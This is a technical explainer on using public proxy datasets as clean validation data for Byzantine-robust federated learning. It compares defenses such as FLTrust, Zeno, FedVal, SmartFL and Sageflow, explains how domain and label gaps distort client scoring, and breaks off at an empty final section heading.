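# Public proxy datasets as stand-in validation data in federated learning

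## Why a federated server wants clean data, and what a public proxy is

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model from updates computed by clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies, without collecting their raw data. A central server coordinates the training. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists several deployments, including next-word prediction in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard; credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank; and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies. Because the raw data stay with the clients, the server cannot check what any of them trained on, and some may send harmful updates. Many defenses therefore give the server a small clean dataset of its own. This dataset could come from public data in a related domain, which costs little and exposes no client's data but may only loosely resemble what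 the clients hold.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Google developed. At the start of a round the server sends the current model parameters $w$ to all clients or to a selection of them. Client $i$ starts from $w$, trains for one or more steps on its own dataset $D_i$, and arrives at parameters $w_i$. It sends back the difference, $g_i = w_i - w$, which is its client update. The server averages the updates, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples, and moves the shared model by the result:

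$$g = \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The next round starts from the new $w$.

Nothing in this formula limits what a client may send. Suppose that 100 clients hold equal amounts of data, so each update has weight 1/100 in the average. A client that multiplies its update by 100 cancels this weight, and its change reaches the shared model at full strength. A single malicious client (also called a "Byzantine client") can therefore move a FedAvg model's parameters to almost any values.

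Such a client can corrupt its training data, for instance by relabeling every apple as a banana, or it can tamper with the update directly. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the shared model wrong on as many inputs as possible, while targeted poisoning is meant to make it wrong only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small logo, and then returns the attacker's answer.

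Backdoors are hard to notice from ordinary accuracy figures. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, 20 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in a FedAvg model that reads handwritten digits. The model misread 2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 4% without an attack, but it gave the attacker's label to every test image that carried the trigger.

### Why comparing updates is not enough

A server without data of its own can only compare the client updates with one another and discard outliers. Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbors. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the largest $k$ and smallest $k$ values of each parameter and averages the rest. All of these rules rely on honest updates lying close together and outnumbering the malicious ones.

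Real clients often break the first half of that assumption. Their data are usually non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from client to client, so an honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update. This can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Cao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, divided so that half of each class went to one group of clients. With no malicious clients, FedAvg had a test error of 16%, trimmed mean 24%, the median 25% and Krum 54%. They attributed the difference to the honest updates that the other three rules exclude.

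Differences among honest clients' updates also make malicious updates harder to detect. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five attacks, including Min-Max. In this attack, the malicious clients move their update as far from the honest average as they can while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The more the honest clients disagree, the farther the malicious update can move. On the same CIFAR-10 task, with a fifth of the clients malicious, attacks built for a particular aggregation rule raised the error of trimmed mean to 72%, of the median to 75%, and of Krum to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

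The second half of the assumption fails when malicious clients are the majority. Trimmed mean has to cut at least as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, so once they make up half of the total, nothing remains to average. Other rules that use only the update vectors have trouble with a malicious majority too. If 60 colluding clients send similar updates and 40 honest ones send different ones, the honest clients are the outliers, and a server that compares only the vectors has no reason to prefer the smaller group. *Robust Federated Learning against both Data Heterogeneity and Poisoning Attack* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that defenses based on update statistics generally did poorly in tests with highly non-IID clients, and that some did not apply at all when 70% of the clients were malicious.

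Cao and colleagues argue that the server lacks a "root of trust". They propose giving it a root dataset, a small clean dataset, whatever its source, that the server uses to judge client updates. Their defense, FLTrust, computes an update from the root dataset and favors client updates that point in a similar direction. With 100 root examples and 60% of the clients malicious, it kept the error on handwritten digits at 4%, the same as FedAvg without an attack. The test conditions were favorable because the clients were IID and the root examples came from the same collection as their data.

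A server that owns clean data still needs the clients because it usually has far too little data of its own. When Cao and colleagues trained a digit model on the 100 root examples alone, its error was 21%, against 5% for FLTrust on the same task with no attack. A dataset too small to learn the task from can thus still be large enough to show roughly which way a good update should point. *FL-OA* (2026), which proposes handing the checking of updates to an outside auditor, argues that root datasets free a defense from the assumption that most clients are honest, but that the need to own a clean one hinders practical use.

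### What counts as a public proxy

A public proxy dataset is an openly available dataset from a related domain, used in place of data from the clients' own distribution. "Openly available" means the server can get it without asking any client. "Related domain" means the shared model can process its inputs and its labels, if the defense needs them, mean roughly what the clients' labels mean. The difficulty is that the proxy's distribution of inputs and labels, $Q(x,y)$, generally differs from that of the clients' pooled data, $P(x,y)$. The difference is a domain gap if it concerns the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels, and a label gap if it concerns the class proportions, the set of classes, or what a class name means.

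In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026), for example, the clients hold CIFAR-10 photographs and the server holds photographs from STL-10, another public image collection.

Other kinds of server data are easy to confuse with a public proxy:

- Matched data follow the clients' pooled distribution, so that $Q = P$; in experiments this usually means that researchers set aside part of a benchmark for the server and divided the remainder among the clients.
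- Consented user samples come from people who agree to hand over some of their own data, or to produce some for the purpose, as when Google had employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset.
- Generated data come from a program or a generative model, like the synthetic letters that *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* gives the server in its handwriting task, where some classes contain only one letter case while the clients' data mix upper and lower case.
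- Data reconstructed from the model are inputs that someone recovers from its parameters or gradients, which Zhang and colleagues list as a privacy leak.

A server can use public data in at least three ways in federated learning, and the effect of a poor match with the clients' data depends on the use. It can pretrain the model on public data before the first round, and the clients' later updates can then correct much of the mismatch. It can also use public data to judge client updates, but a mismatch may lower an honest client's weight or let a malicious update through. Finally, it can transfer knowledge between models by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others on public inputs. FedMD and FedDF use distillation, and the distillation step itself doesn't need labels.

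Two recent papers use public data for purposes other than judging clients. *DART* (2025), a server-side add-on, uses public unlabeled images to help make the shared model more robust, not to accept or reject clients' updates. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) uses public unlabeled data to let clients' personalized models learn from one another. Cutting that public set from 3,000 examples to 250 hardly changed test accuracy, but skewing its class proportions lowered it. The composition of public data can therefore matter more than the amount, even when the server isn't using it to judge clients.

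### Two meanings of "proxy data"

The word "proxy" does not always refer to a public dataset from elsewhere, which makes the published evidence look broader than it is. Xie and colleagues use "proxy data" for the server's data in their defense, SmartFL, which chooses the weights of the client models by fitting their combination to those data. In the experiments, the proxy data are by default 128 examples sampled at random from the benchmark's own training set, and the clients receive the rest. Although a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 is public, the server's data are matched to the clients' because both come from the same pool, so SmartFL's main results do not test a public proxy.

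Xie and colleagues claim that SmartFL helps even when the server's data are "highly different from global distribution". The experiment behind this claim varies the imbalance of the server's sample, measured as the size of its largest class divided by the size of its smallest, but the photographs still come from CIFAR-10. The experiment also uses non-IID clients without poisoning, so it does not show whether a skewed sample would still expose an attacker.

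Other researchers use the same word more loosely. In *FedLBW*, Kundroo, Singh and Kim (2026) give each client's model more weight the lower its loss on a small server-side "proxy dataset". The method is meant to cope with non-IID data and clients that drop out, not to defend against malicious clients. They write that such datasets "can be obtained from public repositories". SmartFL's results do not support the conclusion that a downloaded dataset will do as well as a slice of the clients' own benchmark.

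FLTrust raises the same problem with what it calls root data. Cao and colleagues write that this data "may or may not follow the same distribution" as the clients' combined data, and they test two cases. In Case I, they sample it uniformly from the union of the clients' clean training data. In Case II, they oversample one class from the same union, so the case tests skewed class proportions using inputs from the clients' own source. Their security proof is narrower still because it assumes that the root dataset and every client's dataset are independent samples from one distribution, which rules out both a public proxy and non-IID clients.

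Newer work still assumes a root dataset. BR-DRAG, the defense that Xiao and colleagues published in January 2026, adjusts each client update toward a direction that the server computes from root data, and they name two other recent defenses, FLEST and FLTG, that also depend on such data. They are more explicit than most about where it might come from, listing task-relevant samples that the server already holds, data that an institution owns, and a small set that people contribute with explicit consent and that someone verifies by hand. They don't list public datasets, although a server might already hold one.

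BR-DRAG's root dataset contains 3,000 examples by default. Xiao and colleagues call this consistent with typical choices and cite FLTrust, whose default is 100. If a specialist has to label each example, needing thirty times as many makes a ready-made public dataset more tempting. Xiao and colleagues explain how they clean the pool they draw these examples from, but not where the pool comes from. To simulate a mismatched distribution, they delete three classes from the root dataset, so the mismatch is in the labels, as in FLTrust and SmartFL.

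Some recent papers treat a mismatch between the root dataset and the clients' data as normal. According to *FL-OA*, the two differ in practice. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) responds to the mismatch by moving FLTrust's scoring from one central server to intermediate nodes, each of which handles a group of clients with similar data.

The method of Cao and colleagues requires that the root distribution not deviate "too much" from the overall training distribution. A server with matched data can leave that phrase vague, but one using a public proxy needs to know how different the proxy can be before the server marks down honest clients or trusts malicious ones. That limit depends first on how the defense turns the data into a score.

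## How the server scores client updates with proxy data

A server with a root dataset $D_0$ can measure how well a client's model performs on that data, or it can train on the data itself and compare its own update with the client's. It then converts the result into a weight for that client, which in some defenses is either zero or one. Because the two methods use the examples differently, a proxy that is good enough for one defense may be too poor for another.

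Most of the calculations involve the loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is near 0 for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Below, $L_0(w)$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $w$ on the root dataset.

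### Tests of loss and accuracy

The most direct test is to leave one client out and see whether the shared model improves. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, built two such tests on top of existing aggregation rules such as Krum and trimmed mean. For client $i$, the server computes one shared model $A$ from all the updates and another, $B_i$, from all the updates except client $i$'s. Loss function based rejection, or LFR, then calculates

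$$\text{impact}_i = L_0(A) - L_0(B_i).$$

A large positive value means the shared model is worse with the client than without it. Error rate based rejection (ERR) makes the same comparison using the share of root examples each model gets wrong. The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest impact and aggregates the rest. It has to know $c$, an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, in advance.

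Fang and colleagues tested both rules on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server had 100 examples from MNIST's test set, so its data matched the clients'. An attack designed for trimmed mean raised the error under trimmed mean from 12% to 23%. LFR lowered it back to 12%, but ERR lowered it only to 21%. With 100 examples, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client's update out of 100 will often not change it. The loss also reflects smaller changes, which probably explains LFR's advantage.

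Against an attack built for Krum, LFR lowered the error only from 72% to 58%, compared with 14% without an attack. Leaving out one malicious client has little effect if the other 19 send nearly the same update, because Krum can then choose one of theirs and $B_i$ is about as bad as $A$. The rejection rules sometimes increased the error, as when adding ERR to median aggregation raised it from 19% to 25% under an attack built for trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues point out that such rules can remove honest clients. These tests used matched data, so a server with a public proxy would face the same weaknesses, and any domain or label gap could add to them.

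The bound $c$ is also hard to set. If the server picks clients at random each round, some rounds will have a larger share of malicious clients than the whole population, and $c$ has to cover those rounds too. For this reason, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, had LFR remove 40% of the selected clients, even in experiments where only 10% were malicious. Most of the clients LFR removed in those experiments must have been honest, and honest clients with unusual data were the most likely to be removed.

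Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score each client separately instead of repeating the aggregation. Their clients send gradients $u_i$, and the server moves the model against the gradient with step size $\gamma$. To score a gradient, the server draws a small batch from its data and compares the batch's average loss, $f_r$, before and after a trial step. It also subtracts a penalty, with weight $\rho$, for large gradients:

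$$\text{Score}(u_i) = f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u_i) - \rho\,\|u_i\|^2$$

The server sorts the $m$ clients by score, discards the lowest $b$ and averages the gradients of the others. Here too the server needs an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, since $b$ must be at least that number. But the ranking does not rely on agreement among clients, and the convergence proof requires only one honest client.

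Zeno needs very few examples to score updates. Its batch contained 4 in experiments with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, and in theory one is enough, because the convergence rate does not depend on the variance of the loss estimate $f_r$. But the proof assumes that the estimate is unbiased, $\mathbb{E}[f_r(w)] = F(w)$, where $F$ is the loss over the clients' whole distribution. When Xie, Koyejo and Gupta extend the analysis to non-IID clients, they give the server the entire training dataset. A public proxy violates the assumption, and a larger batch does not help, because averaging over more proxy examples reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

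In Zeno, the server draws a new batch each round after the gradients have arrived, so that malicious clients cannot tailor their gradients to it. This precaution can still work with a public dataset, provided that the dataset is much larger than the batch, because an attacker who downloaded it would not know which few examples the server was about to draw.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted the score to asynchronous training, in which the server applies each gradient as it arrives and has no others to rank it against. The server keeps a gradient $v$ of the loss on its own data, which it recomputes only from time to time to save work. It rescales each incoming gradient $u$ to the length of $v$, and replaces the difference in loss by its first-order approximation, $\gamma\langle v,u\rangle$. It accepts the gradient if

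$$\gamma\langle v,u\rangle - \rho\|u\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how lenient the test is. Because $u$ and $v$ now have the same length, dividing by $\gamma\|v\|^2$ turns this into a condition on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

For small steps, testing how an update changes the loss also tests its direction. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta suggest that the server's data could come from a trusted third party, or from trusted clients who add noise to their examples before uploading them. Their theory requires the expected squared difference between the gradients on these data and on the training data to be at most some constant $V_3$, and their bound on the final error grows with $V_3$. Collecting more proxy examples reduces the part of $V_3$ that comes from sampling, but not the part that comes from using the wrong distribution.

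FedVal, the defense of Valadi and colleagues, scores each class separately and needs no bound on the number of malicious clients. Let $L_{k,i}$ be the loss of client $i$'s model on the root examples of class $k$, let $\bar L_k$ be the average of this loss over the clients, and let $\bar L$ be the average over the whole root dataset. Then

$$S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\!\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k - L_{k,i})}{\text{MAD}_k} + C s_1\right],$$

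where $K$ is the number of classes, $\text{MAD}_k$ is a mean absolute deviation that puts the differences in loss on a common scale, and $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ are settings. The factor with the maximum gives extra weight to classes on which the clients' models do badly. An average client scores $Cs_1$ for each class. With $C = 3$, as in the experiments, and the extra-weight factor at 1, a class adds nothing to a client's score once the client's loss on it is three deviations above the average. The server sets negative totals to zero and weights the updates in proportion to what is left.

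FedVal also uses the root dataset to choose $s_2$. In each round, the server builds a candidate shared model for each of five values of $s_2$ and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the root data. An unrepresentative proxy could therefore distort both the scores and the choice of $s_2$.

The per-class scores require a few labeled examples of every class. On CIFAR-10, one example per class was enough to defend against an untargeted attack, but 75 examples in all were needed against an attack that relabeled horses as deer. Valadi and colleagues recommend a small but comprehensive set and regard ten examples per class as fairly robust. FedVal still converged when 80% of the clients were malicious. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could shift the averages to make its partners' models look better. They think this hardly matters in classification because the loss is limited,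 but cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the server imposes one.

### FLTrust's test of direction

In FLTrust the server never runs the clients' models on its data. It starts from the same shared model $w$ as the clients, trains on the root dataset for the same number of steps, and obtains an update of its own, $g_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

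$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The server then rescales every client update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

If three clients have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.8, their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A client that multiplies its update by 100 gains no influence, because rescaling cancels the factor. The number of malicious clients is not a required input.

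Because of the rescaling, the root dataset determines how far the shared model moves as well as which clients the server trusts. If the model already fits the root examples, $g_0$ is short, and every client's contribution shrinks with it, even if the clients' data could still improve the model a lot.

Cao and colleagues changed one part of FLTrust at a time to see which parts matter. They used MNIST-0.5, a version of MNIST in which half of each digit's examples go to one group of clients. The experiment had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 matched root examples. The Trim attack is designed to defeat trimmed mean and the median. In the Scaling attack, malicious clients plant a backdoor and multiply their updates by the number of clients. The figures are error rates on ordinary test digits.

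| Version | No attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root data alone, no clients | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Server update added with trust score 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Negative cosines kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only longer updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

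Adding the server's own update to the average, with a full trust score of 1, raises the error slightly when there is no attack and from 0.06 to 0.94 under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues explain that the root dataset is small and that a fully weighted server update reduces the honest clients' share of the average. This explains the slight increase well, but it is less clear why one extra honest update should cause such a large increase under this attack. A server with a public proxy has even more reason to leave out its own update, since its dataset would be both small and from the wrong distribution.

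The adaptive attack is also relevant to whether the root dataset has to be secret. The attackers know the aggregation rule, the server's update and every client's cosine. They search for updates that push the shared model as far as possible against its normal direction, given the trust score each update would earn. A public root dataset would give attackers part of this knowledge, because anyone with the data and the current model can approximate $g_0$. FLTrust's error of 0.06 under this attack suggests that the root dataset doesn't need to be secret, at least when the data match.

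Comparing whole vectors can also miss attacks that concentrate on a few key parameters, such as those in work by Kasyap and Tripathy that Valadi and colleagues cite. A model can have so many parameters that a harmful change to a handful of them barely alters the cosine. Better root data would not make the cosine much more sensitive to such a change.

### SmartFL's search for the best mixture

SmartFL, the defense of Yueqi Xie and colleagues (not the Xie of Zeno), drops the separate client scores. The server searches directly for the mixture of client models that does best on its data:

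$$\min_{p}\ L_0\!\left(\sum_i p_i w_i\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Here $w_i$ is client $i$'s model after local training. The conditions on $p$ restrict the search to convex combinations (weighted averages) of the client models. The server adjusts the weights by gradient descent, projecting them back onto the permitted range. A malicious client should end up with a weight near zero because its model raises the loss.

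An alternative to SmartFL is to average the client models, as FedAvg does, and then fine-tune the averaged model on the server's data. With ten clients, SmartFL fits only ten numbers, so around 100 examples can be enough. Fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the network, which may mean millions. Yueqi Xie and colleagues found that it overfits severely when the server has little data, meaning that the model adapts to those few examples and does worse on others. They also consider fine-tuning unlikely to undo the damage once malicious models are in the average.

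Their generalization bound separates the effect of too few examples from the effect of the wrong ones. In a simplified version with a finite number $|\Lambda|$ of possible weightings, the expected loss on the clients' data, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is at most

$$L_0(w) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Lambda|/\delta)}{2|D_0|}} + C_{\text{gap}},$$

where $w$ is the chosen mixture, $\kappa$ reflects how much a single example can change the loss, and $C_{\text{gap}}$ measures the discrepancy between the server's distribution and the clients'. Four times as many examples halve the middle term and leave $C_{\text{gap}}$ where it was. The restricted search does limit what a poor proxy can do, since the server cannot build a model outside the range of mixtures that the clients' models allow. It can still give most of the weight to whichever client happens to resemble the proxy.

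SmartFL has a version for unlabeled data, which uses the clients' combined predictions as labels. Yueqi Xie and colleagues use it only for non-IID clients and not against poisoning, because the quality of those labels isn't guaranteed. Malicious clients would influence the labels that the server uses to score them.

### Sageflow's entropy filter and loss weights

*Sageflow*, by Park, Han and colleagues, addresses malicious clients together with stragglers, which are slow devices whose updates may start from an outdated shared model. The server groups the updates by how outdated they are, applies its defense within each group, and then combines the groups.

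The defense starts with the entropy of a model's predictions. If a model gives probability $p_k$ to class $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log p_k.$$

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when the model spreads the probability evenly over all $K$ classes. A client model with scrambled parameters tends to make uncertain predictions, so the filter can remove it for high entropy without using labels. A model that has learned the wrong labels may be confidently wrong and pass the filter. The server therefore also weights the remaining models by their loss, which requires labels.

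An earlier workshop version, *Handling Both Stragglers and Adversaries for Robust Federated Learning* (2021), computes both quantities on "public data that we assume to be available at the server". This assumes only that the server has access to the data, which could still come from the clients' own benchmark rather than a related domain. Yueqi Xie and colleagues list Sageflow with SmartFL and FLTrust among defenses that use labeled data collected by the server. The word "public" alone therefore doesn't justify counting Sageflow's results as a test of a public proxy.

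### What the scores require of a proxy

Loss tests need the server and the clients to define labels the same way. Suppose a public dataset labels pickup trucks as "car" and the clients label them as "truck". An honest client's model then has a higher loss on the pickups in the root dataset than the model of a malicious client that relabels trucks as cars. SmartFL and the loss weights in Sageflow have the same problem. FLTrust also uses labels to compute $g_0$, but it can tolerate some wrong ones as long as $g_0$ is still closer in direction to the honest updates than to the malicious ones. This is a difference of degree, because a loss test is close to a direction test when the steps are small, as Zeno++ shows.

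All of these defenses use the server's data repeatedly, but FLTrust computes a new gradient $g_0$ from it every round to set both the client weights and the step length. The direction of $g_0$ may be useful early in training, when the model has yet to learn features that the proxy and client data share, and less useful later, when most of what remains to learn is specific to the clients. A useful $g_0$ in the first few rounds would therefore be weak evidence that it is still useful in the last few.

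A proxy that distorts every client's score in the same way does less harm when the server compares clients with one another than when it uses a fixed threshold. If a proxy raises every client's loss by the same amount, the rankings in LFR and the differences from the average in FedVal stay the same. In FLTrust, halving every positive cosine leaves the weights unchanged. Zeno++ accepts gradients using a fixed threshold, so the same halving could make it reject honest ones. An entropy filter with a fixed cutoff could likewise remove honest models that are unsure about unfamiliar images. FLTrust also has a fixed threshold at a cosine of zero, and an honest client that falls below it loses all its influence.

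About 100 examples from the clients' own benchmark, sometimes with skewed classes, were enough for FLTrust and SmartFL. With a public proxy dataset of any size, the scores would still have some error because the proxy doesn't match the clients' data.

### Why clean data can miss a backdoor

Some failures would occur with any clean dataset, so the proxy is not their cause. The clearest case is a backdoor with a trigger, because a clean root dataset contains no triggers. If a backdoored model and an honest one give the same outputs on every root example, any score based only on those outputs, such as accuracy, loss or entropy, is the same for both. Using root data that match the clients' data does not help, even with a larger sample, because clients' ordinary data hardly ever contain the attacker's trigger.

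Like the digit backdoor, a backdoor in another experiment by Cao and colleagues left ordinary accuracy almost intact. The model was trained to recognize activities such as walking and sitting from the smartphone sensors of 30 people. Each person acted as one client, and six clients were malicious. The trigger set every 20th of 561 sensor features to zero, and the attacker's label was "walking upstairs". Under FedAvg, the error on ordinary examples was 4%, compared with 3% without an attack, but the model gave the attacker's label to 81% of the examples with the trigger. A server that tested this model on clean recordings, even from the same people, would have had almost no reason to suspect an attack.

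FLTrust did stop the Scaling attack, which succeeded on at most 3% of triggered examples across six datasets, even though its root data also contained no triggers. FLTrust compares parameter changes instead of predictions, and its rescaling removes the amplification that the attack relies on. The adaptive attack in the same experiments was untargeted, so the experiments do not show what would happen if an attacker shaped a backdoor update to stay close to $g_0$.

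FedVal's backdoor result concerns a different kind of attack, in which malicious clients relabel horses as deer without adding a trigger. The damage appears on ordinary pictures of horses, so a clean validation set with correctly labeled horses can expose it. The server would need examples of the trigger to expose a triggered backdoor. Fang and colleagues describe tRONI, an older method for centralized training that measures a training example's effect on the target classification alone, but it assumes the defender knows the target.

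A fair test of a public proxy therefore needs a second run with matched data under the same attack. If the backdoor succeeds equally often in both runs, the proxy is not the cause. However, a proxy can make the attack worse if someone tampered with it before the server downloaded it, a risk that properly collected matched data avoids. Cao and colleagues warn that root data from the Internet may be poisoned, and that FLTrust may not withstand this. If the public dataset already contains the trigger with the attacker's label, the server's update will point toward the backdoor, and the clients who plant it will receive higher trust scores.

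## Domain gap: what it does to the scores and how it is measured

A server that scores clients on a public proxy measures how well their models or updates fit the proxy's distribution $Q$, but the goal is to measure how well they fit the clients' distribution $P$. A domain gap between the two can take two forms. One is a change in the inputs, where $Q(x)$ differs from $P(x)$ but any given input has the same correct label in both. For example, clients might hold pet photos that they took indoors in poor light, while the public dataset contains sharp, well-lit ones, but the correct label for a photo of a cat is "cat" in both.

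In the other form, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so that $Q(y|x)$ differs from $P(y|x)$. For example, a model might sort aerial photographs of large roofs into greenhouses and warehouses. In the public photographs, greenhouses have pale roofs and warehouses have dark ones, while in the clients' region the reverse is true. Both regions have as many greenhouses as warehouses, and the two words mean the same in both, so there is no label gap. The two collections also look alike, since half the roofs in each are pale. But an honest client's model that relied on roof shade would get every proxy photograph wrong, while a malicious client's model that relied on it after training on swapped labels would get every one right. In an extreme case like this, a proxy can reverse the scores even if its images look just like the clients'.

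### Ranking clients when every model does badly

The argument for public proxies is that the server only has to rank honest updates above harmful ones, not measure their accuracy. An unfamiliar domain may make every model worse without changing their order. If an honest model's error rises from 10% on client photos to 35% on the proxy, and a harmful model's error rises from 40% to 60%, the proxy greatly overestimates both error rates on client photos but still ranks the two models correctly.

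A correct ranking of clients is enough for a defense such as Zeno, which discards the lowest-scoring clients and averages the others. Sageflow also depends on the size of the losses, because it uses them to weight the models. A proxy that raises every loss can bring the weights closer together, so a harmful client may gain influence even if it still ranks last. A larger problem is that the argument only shows that a ranking can stay correct despite a domain gap, and the server's operator needs a reason to expect that it will.

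One such reason would be a bound on how much a model's error can differ between the proxy and the clients' data. Let $e_P(h)$ be the error of model $h$ on the clients' data (its true error) and $e_Q(h)$ its error on the proxy, and suppose the two differ by at most $D$ for every model the server might evaluate. One model's true error could be $D$ higher than its proxy error and another's could be $D$ lower, so the proxy is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their proxy errors differ by more than $2D$. For proxy errors of 0.30 and 0.45, this guarantee requires $D$ to be below 0.075. If $D$ were 0.10, the true errors could be 0.40 and 0.35, and the server would prefer the worse model.

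### The Ben-David bound and SmartFL

Domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained in one domain works in another, offers a value for $D$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a bound for classifiers with two classes. In the notation used here, it is

$$e_P(h) \le e_Q(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P,Q) + \lambda,$$

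where $\mathcal H$ is the set of models under consideration. To find $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, take two models from $\mathcal H$ and compare how often they disagree on client inputs with how often they disagree on proxy inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. It depends only on inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, does depend on labels: it is the lowest sum $e_P + e_Q$ that a single model in $\mathcal H$ can achieve.

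To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On client data, the error of $h$ is at most the rate at which $h$ disagrees with $h^*$ plus the error of $h^*$. Replacing the disagreement rate on client inputs with the rate on proxy inputs adds at most half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. On the proxy, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' errors. The errors of $h^*$ on client and proxy data sum to $\lambda$, which gives the bound. The same steps work with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, so $D = \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda$ is a valid limit for every model in $\mathcal H$.

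In the pet example, one good model could probably handle both bright and dark photos, so $\lambda$ would be small and the distance between the inputs would matter most. In the roof example, the inputs match, so the distance is zero. But a model that relies on roof shade and misclassifies a share $e$ of the proxy photos will misclassify $1-e$ of the clients' photos. The two error rates sum to 1, so $\lambda = 1$. The bound is then at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

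SmartFL's theory uses the same bound. The term $C_{\text{gap}}$ in its generalization bound equals $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H} + \lambda$, with $\mathcal H$ limited to mixtures of the client models that arrived in that round. Limiting the set cannot increase the distance, because it leaves fewer pairs of models that could disagree, but it can increase $\lambda$, because the best available mixture may be worse than the best network overall. The formal version covers two classes, while the image benchmarks in the experiments have ten or a hundred. The bound applies to the loss of the chosen mixture, not to the weight a malicious client receives in it.

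Yueqi Xie and colleagues' convergence proof for SmartFL assumes that, for every mixture, the loss on the server's data and the loss on the clients' data differ by less than a small constant, which is a version of $D$. The server picks the mixture with the lowest loss on its own data, so on that data the mixture is at least as good as an honest client's model alone. On the clients' data, it could be worse by up to twice the constant, the same $2D$ as before. This extra loss can recur in every round, and the final bound multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. Xie and colleagues write that they need the assumption for convenience in the proof. Their experiment with skewed server data does not show how SmartFL performs when a domain gap violates this assumption.

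### Accuracy on the line

The $2D$ condition is sufficient for a correct ranking but not necessary. If a proxy raises every model's error by exactly 0.25, the ranking stays the same. But $D = 0.25$, so the condition guarantees the order only of models whose proxy errors differ by more than 0.50. Whether the ranking changes depends on how much the gap's effect varies between models, which the bound does not measure.

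Experiments on whether model rankings carry over to new data have been fairly encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many models on familiar test data with their accuracy on data from a new source. On variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, models that did better on one usually did better on the other, and the rescaled accuracies lay close to a straight line. The relationship was tighter than domain adaptation theory would predict, but it was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported a more serious exception, finding that in some cases the models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data.

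These findings make it plausible that a proxy from a related domain will rank models sensibly, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in a defense. Researchers can find a clear linear trend when they compare models of very different quality. Clients in one federated round start from the same shared model and train briefly, so their models may differ by only a fraction of a percentage point in accuracy. A proxy that reliably distinguishes a model with 60% accuracy from one with 90% may not distinguish one with 90.1% from one with 90.3%.

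An attacker can also break the pattern deliberately, which none of the models in these comparisons were built to do. A malicious client can download the public proxy and train a model to have a low loss on it and a high loss on data like the clients'. For example, if the proxy contains only daylight photographs, the attacker can damage predictions for photographs taken at night and leave the rest unchanged. Zeno's fresh random batches would not prevent this, because the attacker fits the proxy's whole domain rather than particular examples.

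### When the proxy's gradient still points downhill

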